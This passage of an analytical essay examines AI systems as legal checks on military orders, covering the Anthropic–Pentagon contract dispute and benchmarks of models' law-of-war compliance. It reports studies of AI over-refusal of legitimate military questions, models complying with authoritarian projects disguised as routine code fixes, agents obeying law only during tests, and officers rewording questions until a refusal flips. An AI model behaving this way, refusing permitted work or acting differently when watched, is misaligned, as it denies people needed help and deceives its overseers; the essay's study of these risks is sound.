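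Other participants worried that giving legal duties to software would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Some thought duties would be unworkable without a few rights, such as a right to appeal. The workshop report accepts that agents would need some rights, but far fewer than people have. It also says few participants disputed the central premise that liability will deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. Another limit of the proposal is that agents that rigorously follow the law could become tools of repression in dictatorships.

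### Two limits and a contract

Anthropic's Claude was already in use on the Pentagon's classified networks when the company and the Pentagon began to argue over the terms of its use. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic would accept it only with exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also said that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

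On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, though the military went on using Claude in the war. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which let the department keep a supplier out of its own contracts and those of its contractors. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results.

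| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, two to one |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
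| Status in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against it | In force, while Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The appeals court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic once said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

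According to another law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited. The department also skipped procedures the statute requires before an exclusion, but the court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

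On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic, while a think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

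### Who decides what is lawful

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law, regulations or department policy require human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep control of its safety software.

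OpenAI's limit on weapons covers only what existing rules restrict, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules, including its loosely worded directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says its contract refers to the law and policy in force when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not widen what the department may do. That protection is useful, but someone still has to interpret the old wording.

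In practice, the department's lawyers will usually decide whether a use is lawful, with the Office of Legal Counsel above them. The office's opinion approving the boat strikes, for example, is still secret. If a developer had agreed to "any lawful use" and its model were helping to select boats, the developer would have difficulty finding out, because the work would be on a classified network. If it did find out, it could complain that the use was unlawful, but it could not read the opinion it was disputing.

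Both sides can therefore accept "any lawful use", sincerely promise to obey the law, and still disagree about whether a particular operation is lawful. The contract then favours whoever can act on their own reading first, which is why the Pentagon wants the clause.

### The case against a supplier's limits

The Pentagon has good reasons to resist limits set by a supplier. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove an AI company's management. O'Keefe and his co-authors make a similar argument against what they call value-alignment, in which developers build in their own choice of moral limits. They say developers are a narrow group whose values many citizens do not share, whereas elected legislatures pass laws and people can settle disputes about them in court. Anthropic's two limits deliberately went beyond the law, so on this argument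 they had less legitimacy than a refusal to act illegally would have.

Another practical objection, which persuaded the appeals court, is that a commander who has planned an operation around a model cannot easily replace it halfway through. This objection is strong against a model that refuses unpredictably, but weaker against a written exception that both sides know about in advance, because planners can use another tool for the excluded task. It is also a reason to choose another supplier, but the designation went further and applied to contractors who wanted to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

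The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to law-following AI, even though such AI might seem to offer a compromise because it would in principle accept every lawful use. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court asked whether a supplier might deny or limit functions that the government believes it needs, and did not require hostile intent. An agent that refused an order it judged illegal would be denying such a function. If the ruling stands, a defense secretary could try to exclude the agent as unreliable, much as Hegseth dismissed lawyers he regarded as roadblocks. Congress could prevent this by requiring law-following agents in government, but has not done so.

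### What the developers' own documents say

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents describing how their models should behave, which the Fordham article treats as early steps towards law-following AI. Claude's 2023 constitution included an instruction to prefer the responses least associated with illegal activity. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec was more direct, requiring models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions themselves. The article adds that it was unclear how well the companies' systems followed these instructions.

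Both companies have since revised their documents. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 relies less on rules and more on judgement, and treats the rule of law as one of several values for Claude to weigh. It is much firmer on power. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and helping to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things it must never do. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and gives the same reason as Davidson and his co-authors, that seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people.

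The constitution tells Claude to judge legitimacy by asking whether someone is gaining power through a fair process and acting openly, and whether courts or elections can still check that power. It says Claude's support for such checks need not depend on the law requiring them, because laws can fail or change. A model that followed this might refuse an order that the Office of Legal Counsel had approved. That would make it a better safeguard against a coup that appeared legal, but it would also build a private company's judgement into a military tool, which is what the Pentagon objects to.

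OpenAI kept the rule about "applicable laws", a phrase that raises the same problem of interpretation as "any lawful use". A late 2025 edition of the Model Spec also says that OpenAI's models should never be used for war crimes, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. These limits address particular harms, and the document says less than Anthropic's about how a model should recognise an illegitimate order from a government.

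Neither document is law, and each company can change its own. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models and says some specialised models do not fully fit it. The military used a separate version, Claude Gov, so the published constitution may not reliably show what that model would have refused.

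## How an AI legal check inside a command would differ from a human adviser

An armed force could use AI for legal review in three ways. A commander could ask a model for an opinion, as commanders now ask lawyers. The force could have an AI agent carry out lawful orders and refuse illegal ones, as in the law-following AI proposal. Or a single system could do both, reviewing the plan and then executing it.

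| Role of the AI | What the commander can do after the AI finds an order unlawful | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Change the plan, or go ahead with the same crew and aircraft | The lawyer who objected to the Afghan convoy strike |
| Agent | Change the plan, or find someone or something else to carry it out | A drone crew that refuses to fire |
| Adviser and agent | The same as for an agent | None, since lawyers do not launch missiles |

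The lawyer in the Afghan convoy case said no, but the strike went ahead because the aircrew did not need his consent. If the strike had depended on an AI agent that refused for the same reason, the commander would have had to find a human pilot instead. That would have taken time and given another person the chance to object, or to testify later. O'Keefe and colleagues group law-following design with injunctions and veto points, which stop a government before it breaks the law.

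The effect of an AI agent's refusal depends on how hard it is to get around. If an operator can switch the weapon to manual control, the refusal is little more than advice, but if AI agents have replaced the crews altogether, it may stop the strike.

An agent that both gives the legal advice and acts on it can propose a smaller bomb or a different hour when it refuses a strike. But if it misread the law or the file, the mistake would affect both the advice and the action, with nobody in between to notice.

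### Knowing the rules and applying them

Models answer legal questions well when the question supplies the facts. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. One question described an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer was that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer without being able to tell whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

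*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models apply the law by asking them to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of armed conflict in 92 per cent of the decisions that tested it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and the weakest small model in 31 per cent. Most violations occurred because the model had not identified the legal limit. Three of the tested models also served as the judges, scoring the answers against checklists written by military lawyers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

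A smaller test in the same paper is closer to a legal adviser's job. Li and colleagues asked five models whether 27 decisions were lawful and compared their answers with those of human experts. When the models were given a checklist, their agreement with the experts rose from 71 to 89 per cent, and the share of lawful decisions they wrongly flagged fell from 20 to 6.2 per cent. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 decisions were unlawful, and that the models missed an average of about five of these without the checklist and about two with it. The sample is tiny, and human lawyers had already done the difficult work of turning proportionality into a list of things to check.

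Models may also behave worse when they act over a longer period. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, play states in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The average civilian harm score of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Newer models may do better, but a single-question test could not reveal this drift.

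### Absence

An AI would most clearly improve on a human adviser in availability and capacity. It could have reviewed the Kunduz strike at 1 a.m. without Colonel Klein having to wake anyone. It could also review every strike in a campaign, which no team of lawyers could do with the same care.

However, whoever runs the system decides when the review applies. If the software skipped the review whenever a commander declared "troops in contact", it would have skipped it after Klein's false declaration.

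A unit at the front may also lack a reliable link to a data centre and have to run a small model on its own computer. Li and colleagues found that compressing one such model, Llama-3.2-3B, cut its legal compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent. The compressed version still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. With present technology, AI review is therefore likely to be worst at the front, where lawyers are most often absent.

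### Poor facts

Software can search far more records than a lawyer can, but at Minab an AI would have read the same false label as everyone else unless someone had given it access to the analyst's 2019 note.

Conflicting reports are also a problem. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the information in their scenarios with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share lowered it only to 0.74. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction, much as Klein relied on one informant. The score measures tactics, not legality, but a legal opinion based on the wrong report would be wrong too.

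A lawyer who distrusts a file can phone an analyst or go and ask one in person. An AI can make such enquiries only if its operator has given it the means. An operator who wants approval can also leave out an unfavourable record, and the AI may have no way to tell that anything is missing. On balance, an AI can still be misled by an incomplete file, as a human adviser can, and the problem gets worse if people check less because they trust the software.

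### Pressure to approve

An AI does not face the career pressure that may lead a lawyer to approve a doubtful target, and it does not get tired during a night shift. But a headquarters has other ways to influence its answers.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that companies running AI systems routinely add instructions, which generally take priority over the user's. A headquarters could tell its AI to treat doubtful targets as lawful, and the officer who asks for the legal opinion might never see that instruction. Israeli military intelligence needed months of argument to change its lawyers' minds about the police graduation ceremony, but a headquarters could change its AI's instructions in a minute.

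*Cannot, Should Not, Did Anyway* reports an experiment on this kind of pressure. The experiment gave ten frontier models 221 medical cases and varied the surrounding instructions but not the cases. Under low pressure, the models almost always recognised when they should refuse, but they did worse when the instructions pressed them to comply. It is unknown whether the same happens with targeting law, though nothing about the effect seems specific to medicine.

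Telling an agent to obey the law also does not ensure that it will. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of whether agents in simulated workplaces complied with European AI and data protection law. The best model reached only 70 per cent compliance, and no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) exceeded 39 per cent. All 16 models also broke their own makers' policies, at rates from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3.

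An AI agent may obey the law only during tests, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls "performative compliance". A human lawyer may also behave better when watched, but an army would run many copies of one approved model, so a fault that the tests missed would be present in every headquarters that used it.

### Asking again

In 2003 William Haynes had to wait about two weeks for the draft of a more permissive legal opinion. A staff officer who wanted a more permissive answer from an AI could reword the question in seconds.

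Suppose an order is unlawful, the AI wrongly calls it lawful 5 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent. If the AI is asked 20 times, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, it would still be almost 10 per cent.

In practice, the answers would not be fully independent. A model may give the same answer every time it receives identical words, so repeating the same request would not help. An officer who learns from each refusal which fact to leave out might need far fewer than 20 attempts. A program can also repeat a request by accident, if it discards a refusal because it is in the wrong format and automatically tries again.

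Lawyers in the same building may hear that a colleague has already said no, but separate copies of an AI will not know this unless they share a record. An AI therefore makes opinion shopping worse by default, though the problem is unusually easy to fix. The system can log every question and let the first refusal stand until someone outside the officer's chain of command has reviewed it. An investigator could then read all 20 versions of the question, which would be much better evidence than Haynes's recollections.

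### Overruling and replacement

A commander can overrule an AI adviser as easily as a human one, but an AI agent is harder to overrule unless its designers have told it to accept the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions.

An agent without such an instruction might still defer too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. A model that does this could treat a defence secretary's unlawful directive as a rule to enforce.

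Models may also judge what is reasonable by what is common. In a study that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, human jurors and language models judged a failure to take a precaution mainly by how common the precaution was, and gave less weight to its cost and effectiveness. The legal test for an attack depends on what a reasonable commander would have done, so if a force had stopped checking old records before strikes, an AI might judge another strike without that check to be reasonable.

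Replacing an AI is easier than replacing a lawyer. The public heard about it when Pete Hegseth dismissed senior military lawyers in 2025, but a headquarters could change its model overnight, or retrain it under the same name, and the public might not hear. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that the military AI company EdgeRunner removed most refusals from one of its own models. An AI agent that refuses orders therefore restrains a command only if someone outside the command must approve changes to the model, its instructions and its access to data.

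### Two checks that miss the same orders

A cautious headquarters might want two checks, such as an AI and a lawyer or two AI systems. Suppose each misses 10 per cent of unlawful orders. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1 per cent of those orders (0.10 × 0.10), so ten in every 1,000 get through. If they miss exactly the same orders, 100 get through, as many as with a single check.

Two copies of one model would probably make most of the same mistakes. Two different models might also share many mistakes if their developers trained them on similar text. A lawyer and an AI reason differently, but at Minab both would have started from the same false record. The second check would be better if it used separate facts, for instance if the lawyer looked at a new satellite image while the AI searched the records.

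### Refusing an unlawful order

Models usually refuse openly criminal requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts requesting clear violations of the law of armed conflict, such as the best tactics to terrorise a local population. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 100 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But each prompt was a single request, so the study did not test whether models would keep refusing if a superior insisted or the user tried again.

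Real orders are seldom worded so openly. Officials at Guantánamo asked lawyers to approve "stress positions" and did not call them torture. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* tested how models respond to orders that are unlawful only because of the circumstances, such as an order to edit a document while an investigation is pending. In four corporate-law scenarios, the best models consistently refused the unlawful requests and carried out the lawful ones. Other models did worse, and some refused lawful requests.

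The nearest test of government orders had less encouraging results. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), Hall gave five models 138 scenarios in which governments or companies sought help with projects such as mass surveillance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. When Hall presented the work as a routine change to a program whose code openly served an authoritarian purpose, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. A military AI agent would probably receive much of its work as small technical tasks like this.

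No published experiment appears to have placed a current model in a military command with a superior who keeps insisting on an unlawful order backed by an official legal opinion. Hall gave the models no such role. The lawyers at the Pentagon faced this situation in 2003, so the existing tests provide little evidence of how an AI agent would behave in their position.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

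A soldier under fire may die if an AI refuses a request for help. To measure wrong refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 legitimate questions that soldiers might ask. The 31 public models they tested each refused between 26 and 98 per cent of the questions. These are not the rates for ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, and their company, EdgeRunner, has a commercial interest in showing that civilian models are unsuitable. Johns and colleagues removed violent wording from their multiple-choice questions, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent of them.

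Many refusals also have little to do with the law. Li and colleagues found that the three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet states, although the violence was similar. Such refusals have the drawbacks of a veto without making anybody safer.

In a large campaign, even a small error rate would produce many wrong refusals. If an AI checked 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace of the first day in Iran, and nearly all of them were lawful, the error rates in the 27-case test imply that it would wrongly flag about 62 a day with a checklist and about 200 without one. Lawyers spending half an hour on each would need 31 hours a day with the checklist and 100 without it. Ten lawyers on 12-hour shifts have 120 hours between them, so they could handle either workload.

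An AI check that can refuse an order would work for planned strikes, where refused orders can go to a lawyer for review. Troops under attack cannot wait half an hour for that. For them, a named officer would need the power to override the system at once, and the system could keep a record for a later investigation. Adding a second check would also block more lawful orders. If either check can stop an order and each wrongly stops 5 per cent of lawful ones, together they stop 9.75 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent.

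### Who holds the veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A machine that can refuse orders does take some power from officers. Unlike a commander, a model cannot face a court-martial, and the engineers who trained it may never learn which strike it stopped. Hall, who takes the objection seriously, points out that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or repression, depending on facts the model cannot access.

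Limiting the machine's veto to illegal orders would only partly keep its developers' values out of its decisions. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent needs moral judgement to follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. If so, the developers' values would still affect how the agent interprets the law. This is a serious problem for proportionality, because the law sets no numerical threshold.

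The objection is a better argument against letting certain people write the limits than against having limits at all. Congress could set the limits, and an independent body could test the agents. The officers who would otherwise hold the power are also less accountable than the objection implies, since the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the Baghuz strike.

A force could let an officer outside the commander's chain of command override the AI agent's refusal by signing for the decision. This would leave a person responsible and protect soldiers from some of the agent's mistakes. But if that officer could be dismissed, as senior lawyers were in 2025, for refusing to sign, the agent's refusal would have little more effect than theirs did.
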